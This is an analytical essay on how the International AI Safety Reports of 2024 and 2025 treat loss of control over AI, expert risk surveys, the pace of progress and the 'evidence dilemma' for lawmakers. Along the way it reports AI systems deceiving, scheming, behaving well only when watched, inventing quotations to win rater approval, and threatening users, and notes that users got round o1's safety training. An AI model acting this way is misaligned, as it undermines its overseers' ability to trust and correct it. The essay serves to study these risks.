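Better information was available four months before the interim report came out. In January 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) presented the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time. In the autumn of 2023, the survey team had contacted people with recent papers at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part. Each respondent got one of three questions about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

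| Cause that respondents considered | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

In every row the mean is well above the median, which suggests that a minority gave very high estimates. On the question about control, the middle half of the answers spanned 29 percentage points. Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. The researchers therefore disagreed more than the first group of ten above, who mostly agreed on a small risk, but were less neatly polarised than the second. Answers to the two questions the team had also asked in 2022 had hardly changed.

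The interim report's definition of loss of control includes cases that fall short of catastrophe, but the survey asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment, so these figures do not measure loss of control as the report defines it. Only the survey's second question concerns control, and anyone who answered 10% to it should put the probability of loss of control in the report's broader sense at 10% or higher.

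The combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2022 survey had put the 50% date at 2060. The experts' estimate had moved thirteen years earlier in a single year, which bore directly on the question of whether progress would be slow or rapid.

Respondents agreed more about what to do, with 70% saying that society should prioritise AI safety research more than it does at present. They could hold that view without agreeing on a probability, and it was the survey's most useful result for a government deciding whether to spend money.

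The interim report uses almost none of this. The section on loss of control cites the survey once, along with the 2023 paper and Bengio's written statement to the US Senate, to support the claim that a subset of researchers now expected advanced agents sooner than before. It gives no figures. The section on pace does not cite the survey. The report does state that "several hundred AI researchers" had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. The survey had information on both agreement and disagreement, whereas a list of signatures does not show how many people would have refused to sign.

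### The case for leaving the numbers out

The writers explain that they were cautious because there was little research on how likely loss of control is. Expert opinion could offer some guidance, they wrote, "but it cannot replace research". A probability averaged over hundreds of guesses is still a guess, and readers may trust it more than they should if it is printed in a government document.

The survey's own results support them. Deaths from a loss of control over AI are also deaths from advances in AI, so the second probability in the table should never be higher than the first. Yet its median was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, but the samples were large and random, so the difference probably came from the wording. Wording had a much bigger effect on timelines. When the team asked about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the date for a 50% chance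 moved from 2047 to 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this. They say that experts in a subject often forecast badly, and mention a related study in which college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed by almost six orders of magnitude, depending on how the researchers asked.

Another worry is that only 15% of those contacted took part, and people who care about AI risk may have been more willing to answer. In the later journal version of the paper, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report that most groups responded at similar rates. This reduces the worry, but it cannot rule out that, within those groups, people who answered held different opinions from those who didn't. The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which ran the survey, gives the best reply to the complaint about wording. Four versions of the question about extinction or similarly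 bad outcomes all produced medians of 5% or 10%, so the finding that the typical researcher saw at least a 5% chance does not depend on one phrasing.

It is also unclear whose opinion should count. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a later survey, found that many skilled AI researchers had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. It quotes the prominent researchers Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. In the 2023 survey, people who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates. It is hard to tell from a survey whether they were better informed or whether people who were already worried chose to think about it more.

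Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes how the headlines in January 2024 all said some version of the same thing, that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The headlines left out the spread of answers, the effect of the wording and the response rate. The interim report in May contained no such figure for journalists to lead with.

These are good arguments against the report stating its own probability of loss of control, but much weaker ones against describing the disagreement. The IPCC's rules for thin evidence would probably have prevented the report from stating a probability too. But the procedures told the writers to say where experts disagree and why, and the number of people on each side is surely part of that. They could have added two sentences giving the survey's question, sample size, median, spread and response rate, followed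 by a warning about the question's wording. This would not have committed Bengio's team to any view of the risk itself, and it would have shown readers that many AI researchers were concerned but few gave very high estimates.

### The Irish objection and the call for resources

Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, the Irish nominee, was the only panel member with remaining objections, which the report prints on a page called "Differing views". He thought the tone "excessively negative". Although the report notes that the future of AI is not fixed, he feared that its language could make the outlook for humanity seem bleak whatever anyone did, and so weaken its effect on policymakers. He also asked that later editions cover the effects of generative AI on information, education and democracy, the range of regulatory approaches to those effects, and the use of human rights assessments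 before anyone builds or deploys a system. He called the absence of such assessments a significant omission.

His complaint about tone is partly about scope. The writers set out to study risks and said they would not assess the benefits comprehensively, so a gloomy document was to be expected. His point about policymakers is harder to dismiss, since a minister who thinks nothing will help has no reason to fund anything.

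Only one of the 32 nominees, who came from countries as different as China, Saudi Arabia and the United States, put an objection on record. The writers had made it easy to agree by reporting every position without saying how common each one was, which left little to object to. The contributors say in the conclusion that they continue to disagree on several questions, "minor and major".

The conclusion also contains the report's one clear piece of advice. The writers argue that AI will probably have profound effects and may keep advancing quickly, so the precautionary principle makes it urgent to "broker consensus" and to fund work on studying and reducing the risks. The precautionary principle holds, roughly, that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for failing to act against a serious threat. The argument needs only the possibility of rapid progress and the likelihood of a large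 impact, both of which the earlier chapters support, so it applies whichever of the three camps is right about loss of control.

The introduction, however, leaves this decision to policymakers, who must judge how much "prudence and caution" to show towards risks that remain ambiguous. Invoking the precautionary principle makes that judgement for them. The advice is modest, and most of the researchers in the 2023 survey would have supported it. But the sentence appears only in the conclusion, on page 83. The executive summary, which is as far as many officials would have read, says that much depends on the choices of governments and does not mention precaution.

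### Seoul

The ministers who introduced the report mainly concluded from it that more research was needed. In her foreword, Michelle Donelan, the UK technology secretary, praised it for showing the gaps in current knowledge and hoped it would prompt the research and policy work needed to close them. Lee Jong-Ho, the science minister of South Korea, which co-hosted the Seoul summit with the UK, mentioned the possibility of autonomous systems "exceeding human control". He hoped for balanced discussions that would lead to measures suited to both developed and developing countries. Neither minister referred to the precautionary principle.

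At the summit on 21 and 22 May, ministers went a little further. In their closing statement, they recognised that AI systems able or inclined to evade human oversight could pose severe risks, and noted the importance of gathering more empirical data on highly autonomous systems. Like the interim report, the statement gave no probability for the risk. The UK also announced grants for safety research.

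## The full report of January 2025 on loss of control and the pace of progress

The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), came out on 29 January 2025, less than two weeks before the next summit, in Paris. It had 96 contributors, up from 75, and 29 writers, up from 16. The advisory panel grew to 33 members with the addition of a nominee from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The new senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had warned publicly that AI might escape human control, and Daron Acemoglu, an economist who expected AI to have fairly modest economic effects.

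Bengio had kept companies out of the interim report, but this time 14 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, reviewed the report, as did 19 civil society groups. OpenAI is not on the list, although much of the new evidence on loss of control comes from tests of its o1 model. The UK government says the chair and writers considered all the feedback and included it "where needed". Nobody had to publish the comments, so readers cannot easily tell whether a company's objection changed a passage.

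The writers also gave the chapters on individual risks a more consistent layout, with definitions, developments since May 2024, gaps in the evidence and challenges for policymakers. Section 2.2.3, on loss of control, grew from about three pages to ten.

### What counts as loss of control

The full report defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it if it behaves in unwanted ways. Its definition of loss of control requires that there be no clear path to regaining control but, unlike the interim report's, does not mention harm.

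The systems must also be outside everyone's control, not just their developer's. A criminal who directs an AI system in a cyberattack still controls it, so the attack counts as malicious use. If the criminal tells the system to resist all further interference, including the criminal's own, the result is loss of control.

The International AI Safety Report distinguishes between passive and active loss of control. In the passive kind, people hand important decisions to AI systems and stop checking them, either because the decisions are too fast, complex or opaque to follow or because people trust the systems. Psychologists have documented many cases of people complacently accepting recommendations from automated systems, and competition adds to the pressure to delegate. In the active kind, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for example by hiding what they are doing or making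 themselves hard to shut down.

The rest of the section covers only active loss of control, which most researchers in the field have focused on. It leaves out passive loss of control, which would not require an AI system to deceive anyone. The International AI Safety Report says that passive loss of control has received particularly little study.

A later paper, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), objects more broadly that much of the literature never explains what control is and treats the problem as a failure to constrain an AI system. It focuses more on whether people keep control of the things they depend on, such as a reliable food supply, which AI could badly disrupt without taking control of anything itself. The 2025 definition would not cover such a disruption if somebody could still switch the systems off.

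### The ten capabilities

According to the 2025 report, the likelihood of active loss of control within a given period depends mainly on whether AI systems will become able to undermine human control and whether any of them would do so. These questions require different evidence. Researchers can test for an ability by giving a model a task, but a tendency to use that ability may appear only in situations that no tester thought to create.

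On ability, the writers list ten "control-undermining capabilities" that researchers, many of them at AI companies, have proposed.

| Capability | What the system could do |
|---|---|
| Agent capabilities | Act on its own, make and carry out plans, delegate tasks and use many kinds of tools |
| Deception | Behave in ways that systematically give others false beliefs |
| Scheming | Find ways to reach goals that involve evading oversight |
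| Theory of mind | Infer and predict people's beliefs, motives and reasoning |
| Situational awareness | Use information about itself, how people can modify it and where it is running |
| Persuasion | Persuade people to do or believe things |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Create or maintain copies of itself and adjust how it does so |
| AI development | Modify itself or build other AI systems with greater abilities |
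| Offensive cyber capabilities | Develop and use cyberweapons |
| General research and development | Do research and develop technology in many fields |

The report explains that terms such as "scheming" describe only behaviour and do not imply that a system is sentient or thinks as a person does.

Nobody knows which combination of these abilities would be enough, or at what level. It would depend on where people use the system. A system with access to critical infrastructure might need less skill than one that can only exchange text with a user. The threshold could also rise if people improve their safeguards, which some advances in AI may help them do.

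Experts agreed that the systems of late 2024 could not create any meaningful risk of active loss of control, but some of the ten abilities had begun to appear in rudimentary form. Before releasing o1, OpenAI carried out or commissioned tests for all ten. An outside research organisation hired by OpenAI reported strong gains on theory-of-mind tasks and the basic abilities needed for simple scheming. The report calls the overall advance "modest" and notes that many of the abilities have no widely accepted tests, and that researchers disagree about how to interpret the results of existing tests.

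### Whether a system would use them

An AI system that could undermine human control would not necessarily do so. The simplest reason it might do so is that someone wants it to. One founding figure of modern machine learning has argued that "we should not resist succession" by AI, and other people might act out of malice or to protect a system from interference. Without adequate safeguards, one determined person with a sufficiently capable system might be enough to cause a loss of control. Researchers had done little work on preventing this, and evidence about how many people would try was limited.

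Most of the discussion concerns misalignment, a tendency of an AI system to use its abilities in ways that conflict with what people intend. Mild cases were already common. An early version of one leading chatbot threatened to blackmail, hack and expose a philosophy professor, which neither its developer nor its user had wanted. The report examines what researchers knew about the causes of such failures to assess whether they foreshadowed worse ones.

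One cause is goal misspecification, in which developers reward the wrong behaviour. In one experiment, people with limited time rated an AI system's summaries. They missed many errors, and the system learned to write summaries that were more convincing but less accurate, some with invented quotations that the raters believed were real. As AI takes on harder tasks, people will probably find its work harder to judge. But training on human feedback had made chatbots much less likely to produce offensive text, and early experiments suggested that AI could help people give faster or more accurate feedback. The report describes the evidence as mixed on whether the problem will grow or shrink.

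Another cause is goal misgeneralisation, in which developers reward the right behaviour but the system learns the wrong goal from it. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a simple AI system for picking up a coin in a video game, where the coin was at first always in the same place. The system learned to go to that place, and when the researchers moved the coin, it ignored the coin and still went there. Training on a wider range of examples usually reduces this kind of error, and the report found little evidence that it was a major cause of misalignment in general-purpose AI.

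A system with situational awareness could misgeneralise in a more worrying way. If it could tell when people were watching, it might learn to behave well only under observation, much as a dog scolded for jumping on the sofa may learn to stay off it only while its owner is at home. Researchers call this deceptive alignment, in which a system appears, at least at first, to share its overseers' aims but does not. One experiment suggested that standard safety techniques cannot easily detect and remove some forms of it. However, researchers had studied it mainly in settings built for the purpose, and there was little evidence about how likely it was to arise in ordinary training.

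The full report also returns to the interim report's mathematical models, in which most goals give a capable agent a reason to avoid interference. It repeats the objection about random goals and adds that these models assume an AI system has goals, although researchers do not understand well what a goal is in a language model and cannot observe one directly. A theorem about agents with fixed goals may therefore not apply to current language models.

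The possible consequences of losing control include human extinction, although researchers have described the path from loss of control to catastrophe "only in broad strokes". The report calls for better measurements of what AI systems can do, clearer analysis of which abilities would be needed for loss of control, more study of misalignment in existing systems, research on whether alignment gets easier or harder as abilities grow, and more realistic mathematics. It also calls for independent evaluators to do some of this work, because companies have a financial interest in the results of tests on their own products.

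The section ends by discussing when governments should prepare, without making a recommendation. If progress is extremely rapid and deceptive alignment is common, a government that waits for clear evidence might not have time to build the capacity to test and govern AI. But preparation has costs, and the danger may never materialise. The International AI Safety Report calls this choice the "evidence dilemma".

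### How the dispute comes to depend on the pace of progress

The International AI Safety Report says in section 2.2.3 that if AI progress is extremely rapid, nobody can rule out that AI will develop abilities sufficient for loss of control within several years. If progress is slower than that, the report says, such abilities are unlikely to appear in that time.

Much of the disagreement about loss of control therefore comes from disagreement about timelines. Suppose two experts agree that extremely rapid progress would bring a 50% chance of sufficient abilities within several years, and that those abilities would bring a 10% chance of losing control. For simplicity, they ignore the risk if progress is slower.

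| | Chance of extremely rapid progress | Chance of sufficient abilities, given that pace | Chance of losing control, given those abilities | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 4% | 50% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Second expert | 60% | 50% | 10% | 3% |

These figures are invented, but they show how the two could agree entirely about alignment and still differ fifteenfold. One might call the risk implausible while the other says it deserves attention. Their dispute would be about chips, data and algorithms rather than deception or goals.

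Pace explains only part of the dispute. An expert who expects extremely rapid progress but thinks alignment will be easy might replace the 10% with 0.1% and reach a lower estimate than either of the others. Pace also matters less over a longer period, because if AI systems are likely to gain sufficient abilities at some point this century, the main question is whether they would use them.

The finding is also close to circular. Because the report does not specify how fast "extremely rapid" is, a sceptic could take it to mean only that dangerous abilities will arrive soon if progress is fast enough to produce them soon. The finding is still useful to governments, because some of the things that determine the pace of progress, such as the size of training runs, are much easier to monitor than an AI system's intentions.

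People's opinions on the two questions tend to go together. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* describes two outlooks among AI experts, one that treats AI as a controllable tool and one that treats it as an uncontrollable agent. Experts' outlooks correlated strongly with when they would prefer human-level AI to be developed. Participants who had never heard of basic ideas in AI safety were less worried and more likely to see AI as a tool. The correlation cannot show which belief came first, but it suggests that better forecasts of progress would not settle the matter for everyone. A year later, *International AI Safety Report 2026* traced the disagreement to three sources, adding how people will deploy AI to the earlier two, its abilities and its tendencies.

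### How far companies could scale

Section 1.3 covers the pace of progress. If the computing power used for training kept growing about fourfold a year, developers would be training models with roughly 100 times the computing power of GPT-4, one of the largest models of 2023, by the end of 2026 and about 10,000 times by 2030. Better algorithms were also cutting the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, or 27 by the end of 2026, though this estimate is less certain. Together, these give an effective increase of around 2,700 times by the end of 2026. The interim report's figures had implied an increase of between 120 and 2,000 times.

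Most of this growth came from spending. A dollar bought about 1.35 times as much computing power each year, so companies had to spend roughly three times as much to get a fourfold increase. If spending kept growing at that rate, the biggest training run of 2030 would cost more than a thousand times what GPT-4's did. The International AI Safety Report says it is unclear whether the returns would justify the cost.

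They were more confident that it was physically possible. Relying largely on a 2024 analysis by Sevilla and colleagues, they consider four constraints.

| Constraint | The difficulty | Estimated limit by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | The largest run would need 1 to 5 gigawatts | Probably high enough for the current rate of growth |
| Chips | A new factory takes three to five years to build, and companies compete for the supply | About 100,000 times GPT-4 |
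| Training data | Human-written text on the internet could run out by 2030, though images, video and other data would help | 1,000 to 10 million times GPT-4 |
| Moving data between chips | Very large runs must pass information among a huge number of chips | Somewhere from 10,000 to 10 million times GPT-4 |

The projection for 2030 is within most of these estimates but not all. It is ten times the lowest estimate for data, which fourfold annual growth would reach in about 2028. It also equals the lowest estimate for moving data between chips. The writers conclude that growth can likely continue at the current rate until 2030 and is more likely to become infeasible after that.

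The writers had become more optimistic about electricity since May 2024. They now cited the data centre purchase mentioned in the interim report as evidence that energy would probably not limit the trend this decade. Two of them worked at Epoch AI, a research organisation whose data the report uses for the growth in computing power. Epoch AI was probably the best source available, but its staff were in effect reviewing their own organisation's work.

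### What more computing power buys

Training a much larger model does not guarantee a much more useful one. Scaling laws had held while computing power grew by a factor of between a million and a billion. The report states that nobody had scientifically established a breakdown in these laws, "despite ongoing news reports".

Test scores had risen from about 5% on the MATH problems in 2021 to 94.8%, scored by o1, three years later. Sceptics replied that models often reproduce patterns from their training data, which in some cases had included the answers to the test. They could also point to odd failures, such as a model trained on text stating that Olaf Scholz was the ninth chancellor of Germany that could not always correctly name the ninth chancellor.

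But memorisation cannot explain all of AI systems' performance, because they had reached medal standard at the international olympiads in mathematics and computer science, where the problems are new. The International AI Safety Report notes that a model may memorise some things and reason about others, so evidence of one does not rule out the other.

The main new argument for rapid progress was inference scaling, which means giving a finished model more computing power to work on each problem. OpenAI had trained o1 to write out long chains of intermediate steps by rewarding the chains that led to correct answers. Inference scaling gave developers another way to improve their models if bigger training runs began to yield less. It worked best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Nobody yet knew how well it would carry over to fields like medical research,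 where checking a result can take years.

AI might also speed up its own development. In an experiment by Wijk and colleagues (2024), AI agents did better than human experts at open-ended AI research engineering when both had two hours or less. With eight hours or more, the humans did better. If AI agents came to outperform experts on increasingly long tasks, they could do a growing share of the work of improving AI, which is one of the likelier routes to extremely rapid progress. The report says that the effect of such automation on the pace of progress "has received little study".

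The full report says that AI could advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly in the coming months and years, and that both expert opinion and the available evidence support each possibility. This claim is slightly stronger than the interim report's, which referred only to what experts thought. It is still difficult to use because it does not indicate which pace is most likely.

### The chair's note on o3

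The writers considered evidence published before 5 December 2024. Later that month, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had done much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. Bengio responded with a two-page note at the front of the report.

On some of the tests, he writes, o3 outperformed many, but not all, human experts. It also achieved a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test "that many experts, including myself, thought was out of reach until recently". The test was ARC-AGI, which asks a system to work out a rule from a few examples. Sceptics cited in the interim report had thought deep learning lacked this ability.

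Bengio takes the results as evidence that the pace of progress may stay high or even increase. Inference scaling is expensive, but R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, showed that researchers were bringing the cost down. He cautions that nobody outside OpenAI had information about how o3 handled open-ended work, and that there was no evidence to confirm or rule out major new risks. He asks readers of the risk assessments to keep in mind that AI had gained abilities since the contributors wrote them.

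Markers beside several key findings and at the start of the section on pace direct readers to the note. The section on loss of control, 2.2.3, has no marker, although Bengio names loss of control as one of the risks that the results affect. By the report's own reasoning, evidence of faster progress should make loss of control within several years harder to dismiss, but someone who read only section 2.2.3 would not learn of the new evidence.

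The report was out of date on an important point within eight weeks of its cutoff. The writers could hardly have worked much faster, since 96 people had contributed and dozens of organisations had reviewed the text. A yearly report can still explain well what experts disagree about and why, because those arguments change slowly, but it is a much less reliable guide to what the best systems can do.

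### The wording in 2024 and 2025

The two editions describe many of the same disputes in slightly different words.

| Topic | Interim report, May 2024 | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| The middle view on loss of control | "low-likelihood risks that deserve consideration due to their high severity" | "a modest-likelihood risk that warrants attention due to its high potential severity" |
| Period covered by that description | None given | "within the next several years" |
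| Preparation, if the risk is large | Could require fundamental technical progress; unclear whether this would take many years | Will require substantial advance work |
| The 2023 statement on extinction risk | Does not refer explicitly to loss of control | Loss of control was among the concerns behind it |
| The case for slow progress | Some experts think a slowdown is "by far most likely" | Slow progress is one of three possibilities |
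| Training computing power by the end of 2026 | 40 to 100 times the largest models of 2023 | Roughly 100 times |

All of these changes make the risk sound larger or closer. The change from "low" to "modest" is probably the most striking, and the new time limit makes it bigger than it looks. An event cannot be more likely to happen in the next several years than to happen at all, so a modest chance within that time implies at least a modest chance overall.

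The change in wording does not show that experts had raised their estimates. Neither edition gives a probability for "low" or "modest", and someone could use both words for 5%. The sentence describes the opinion of an unnamed group of experts, and the report cites no survey showing that they had changed their minds. An editor may have thought that "low-likelihood" understated how worried these experts were. A larger group of contributors, the companies' comments and the tests of o1 could each have influenced the wording too. The report lacks the IPCC's fixed terms and published review comments, so readers cannot tell why the wording changed.

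*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes the new sentence to show that experts had not agreed on the likelihood of loss of control. It concludes that researchers need better methods of assessing the risk, and suggests estimating how likely each of the most promising strategies for controlling AI is to work.

### No "Differing views" page

The contents list of the 2025 report has no page for objections, such as the one Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland used in 2024. The same UK government procedures covered both publications. Neither the report's introductory pages nor the government's web page about it explains the absence.

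The most likely explanation is that the writers addressed Seoighe's complaints. He was still on the panel, and he had worried that the tone would make the future look bleak whatever people did. One key finding in the 2025 report begins "AI does not happen to us" and warns against fatalism. He had also asked for more on human rights, and the new edition refers to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in its sections on fake content and jobs. These changes closely match his requests, though nothing shows that the writers made them because of him.

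Some members may also have still had objections but chosen not to record them, since doing so was optional. The contributors do say they disagree on several questions. The missing page is therefore weak evidence that the 33 nominees agreed about loss of control.

### Too alarmed or too mild

The 2025 report seems to have attracted little published criticism of its balance. Its structure probably helped, because sceptics and pessimists can both find their own views in it.

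A sceptic could still object that the section on loss of control mentions extinction in its first paragraph but admits only pages later that nobody has worked out how it would happen. A later review gives this objection some support. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies a structured test of validity to influential studies of the subject and rates their case as only "weakly plausible". The review chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking positive results, so a fairer sample might have looked even weaker.

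The 2025 report had made many of the same points, including that most work on deceptive alignment took place in artificial settings. The review also has limits. It examined each property of AI systems separately, whereas the 2025 report is concerned with combinations of abilities. It left out passive loss of control, its scoring involved judgement, and it notes that findings in this field go out of date quickly. Weak evidence for a danger does not show that the danger is small, and a government has to plan for both a small danger and a serious one.

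From the other side, someone who thinks loss of control is likely could complain that the report gave equal space to the view that it is implausible, without saying how many experts held that view. Section 2.2.3 gives no figures from the survey by Grace and colleagues, published a year earlier, although ten pages left room to report them and explain their weaknesses.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), the most direct outside criticism of the report, challenges its approach to safety. The paper comes from system safety, a branch of engineering that studies how accidents arise from the interaction of machines, people and organisations. It calls the report's main conclusions comprehensive and informative, but objects that the chapter on managing risk deals mostly with technical fixes. The report's writers had found that AI developers could not offer any of the quantitative risk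 estimates or guarantees available in other safety-critical fields. According to the paper, this should alarm policymakers and is a sign that they need to think about safety differently.

The International AI Safety Report does discuss some causes of danger outside the technology, such as competition between companies and the information that developers keep from governments. It was also not allowed to recommend policies, which limited what it could say about how governments and companies should organise themselves. A writer can describe a technical method without appearing to endorse a law, but it is much harder to explain how a regulator should supervise an AI company without giving advice.

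## Deciding before the evidence is in: the "evidence dilemma" and its use in lawmaking

The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* could not tell governments how likely a loss of control was, or how soon AI might become capable of causing one. It used the term "evidence dilemma" for the position this left them in. The term appears in the key findings, the executive summary and the chapter on managing risk.

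Measures that a government takes on limited evidence "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary", but waiting for stronger evidence "could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible", for instance if AI's abilities improve in a sudden leap. The International AI Safety Report gives the example of students using AI to cheat, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. Schools and universities could still respond the year after by changing how they examine people, but a response that late would not help against an irreversible harm.

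AI companies already hold some of the evidence that governments lack. They share only limited information about their systems, especially before release, and give both commercial and safety reasons for this. Governments that wait for more evidence therefore often depend on companies to disclose it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* as a whole aims to help policymakers with this dilemma. It also describes the danger of acting too early in stronger terms, as "entrenching ineffective interventions". An ineffective rule does much more damage when it is entrenched than when a legislature can repeal it the following year.

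### A worked example

Suppose a government is considering a safety rule that would cost £10 billion, including the benefits people lose because companies release products later. The rule would completely prevent a harm that may never come but would do £1,000 billion of damage if it did. The government could instead wait for a test of whether the harm is coming, and adopt the rule only if it is needed. But if the result arrives after the harm, or wrongly indicates that no harm is coming, the country suffers the full damage.

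Let *p* be the probability that the harm is coming, and *q* the probability that the test gives a correct warning in time. Acting now costs 10 whatever happens. On average, never acting costs *p* × 1,000, and waiting for the test costs *p* × (*q* × 10 + (1 − *q*) × 1,000).

| Chance of harm | Act now | Never act | Wait, with a 90% chance of a timely warning | Wait, with a 50% chance of a timely warning |
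|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 5% | 10 | 50 | 5.5 | 25 |
| 20% | 10 | 200 | 22 | 101 |

If the chance of harm is 0.5%, waiting is the right choice however bad the test is, because even doing nothing costs less than the rule. At 20%, waiting costs more than acting in both columns. At 5%, the choice depends on how likely the test is to give a warning in time. Waiting costs about half as much as acting if that likelihood is 90%, and two and a half times as much if it is 50%. The two options cost the same at about 81%.

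The government can decide without a precise estimate of the probability of harm. If the chance of a timely warning is 50%, acting now is cheaper whenever the chance of harm is above about 2%. An expert who puts that chance at 3% and one who puts it at 60% should therefore both advise acting now, while an expert whose estimate is below 2%, such as 0.1%, should advise waiting. In the two invented groups of ten experts used earlier to discuss the interim report, nine of the first group and six of the second would advise acting now.

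The example so far deals with rules that turn out to be unnecessary, but rules can also be ineffective, which changes the answer. Suppose a rule written today has only an even chance of working, while one written after the test would certainly work. If the chance of harm is 5%, acting now costs 10 for the rule plus 25 in expected damage, or 35 in all. Waiting for the less reliable test costs 25. Lawmakers who don't know whether a danger is real can therefore have a reason to act early, but they often have a reason to wait if they don't know what would prevent it.

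The government could also require companies to report what they know about their models. Suppose this costs 1 and raises the chance of a timely warning from 50% to 90%. The total expected cost falls to about 6.5, which is less than the cost of acting now and far less than the cost of waiting without the reports. If the reports raised the chance only to 60%, the total would be about 21, and the government would do better to adopt the rule at once.

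All these figures are invented, and nobody knows the real chance of a timely warning about AI. The 2025 report gives reasons to think that chance is fairly low. Existing tests often miss hazards and can overestimate or underestimate what a model can do, because test conditions differ from the real world. Users found ways around the safety training of OpenAI's o1 model within days of its release.

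### If-then commitments and safety cases

The *International AI Safety Report* says that two kinds of arrangement "may reduce this dilemma". One triggers specific safeguards when new evidence of a risk appears. The other requires developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model.

The first kind includes if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to take certain precautions if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability. One company had promised to put in place several layers of defence against misuse, but only once it found that a model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

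In the worked example, an if-then commitment raises the chance that protections are in place in time, because nobody has to negotiate a response after the warning. It also lets people who disagree about when a danger will appear agree on what to do if it does. A sceptic who thinks models will never reach the threshold gives up very little by agreeing to the commitment.

But the commitment depends on the quality of the test that triggers it. The 2025 report describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that safety tests were not yet thorough enough to support the commitments companies had already made. A model can pass every test and still be unsafe. Risk also depends on who uses the model and what other defences exist, not just on what the model can do. Developers often decided for themselves how much risk to tolerate, so the company that wanted to release a model also chose what evidence would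 stop the release.

The second kind of arrangement can be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Regulators already require safety cases for aircraft, medical devices and defence software. The developer identifies the hazards, models how things could go wrong and assesses the precautions. It has to show that the risk stays below the regulator's limit. For an advanced AI system, the developer might try to show that it could not cause an unacceptable outcome even if someone put it on unmonitored servers with a lot of computing power.

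Under an if-then commitment, a developer may proceed until evidence of danger appears, whereas under a safety-case rule, it may not proceed until there is evidence of safety. The burden of the remaining uncertainty falls mostly on the public in the first case and on developers in the second.

Safety cases are difficult because computer scientists could not guarantee that a given AI system would never do a given thing. A regulator that demanded proof would in effect ban the most capable models, while one that accepted a plausible argument might get a long document that did little to improve safety. It would also need enough expertise to find what the developer had left out. The 2025 report mentions one remedy, having outside experts write a rival "risk case" for the regulator to read alongside the developer's safety case.

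### Whether the framing is neutral

The 2025 report "does not recommend specific policies", so its account of the dilemma ought not to favour acting or waiting. The report describes the dangers of each in one short passage and does not say which are worse.

The rest of the document is less balanced. It has nearly a hundred pages on the harms AI might cause (the £1,000 billion in the worked example) but very little on what precautions would cost (the £10 billion). It calls AI's benefits vast but leaves them out of scope, and it does not discuss how regulation might affect how fast companies develop AI and people adopt it. These omissions probably make early action look more attractive than it would in a complete comparison.

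Calling the problem a dilemma may have the opposite effect, because the word suggests a choice between two bad options, and a government that believes this may well pick the one that requires no legislation. The passage also treats all early measures alike, although evidence too thin to justify banning a model may be enough to justify requiring its developer to submit a form. It mentions early warning systems as a way to ease the dilemma, but a government could start by trying to obtain better evidence.

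The framing leans slightly towards preparation. It is much more restrained than the interim report's appeal to the precautionary principle, and people on either side of the debate can quote it.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Several people who worked on the 2025 report have disagreed about how much evidence a government should need before acting. Rishi Bommasani, one of its writers, and sixteen co-authors argued in 2024 that policies that commit a government heavily should require a high standard of evidence for the risk. Stephen Casper, another of the report's writers, thought this kind of argument could do harm, and set out to show why in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025).

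They quote a wide range of people who had asked for more evidence. In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most advanced models, and wrote that the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to him opposing the bill, arguing that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted governments to keep to existing regulation until they understood AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems.

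There is a good case for this caution when a rule is expensive. Companies and their customers start paying for it at once, whether or not the danger is real, and lawmakers may choose the wrong remedy. For example, some proposals apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The 2025 report calls training compute an unreliable proxy for risk, and such a threshold would miss the gains from inference scaling.

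Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is biased, so a government that relies on it will systematically neglect some risks. Companies disclose what suits them. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published an explanation. Some effects are much harder to study than others. And a disaster without precedent leaves no record beforehand. Engineers took false comfort from the space shuttle Challenger's nine successful launches before it was destroyed on its tenth.

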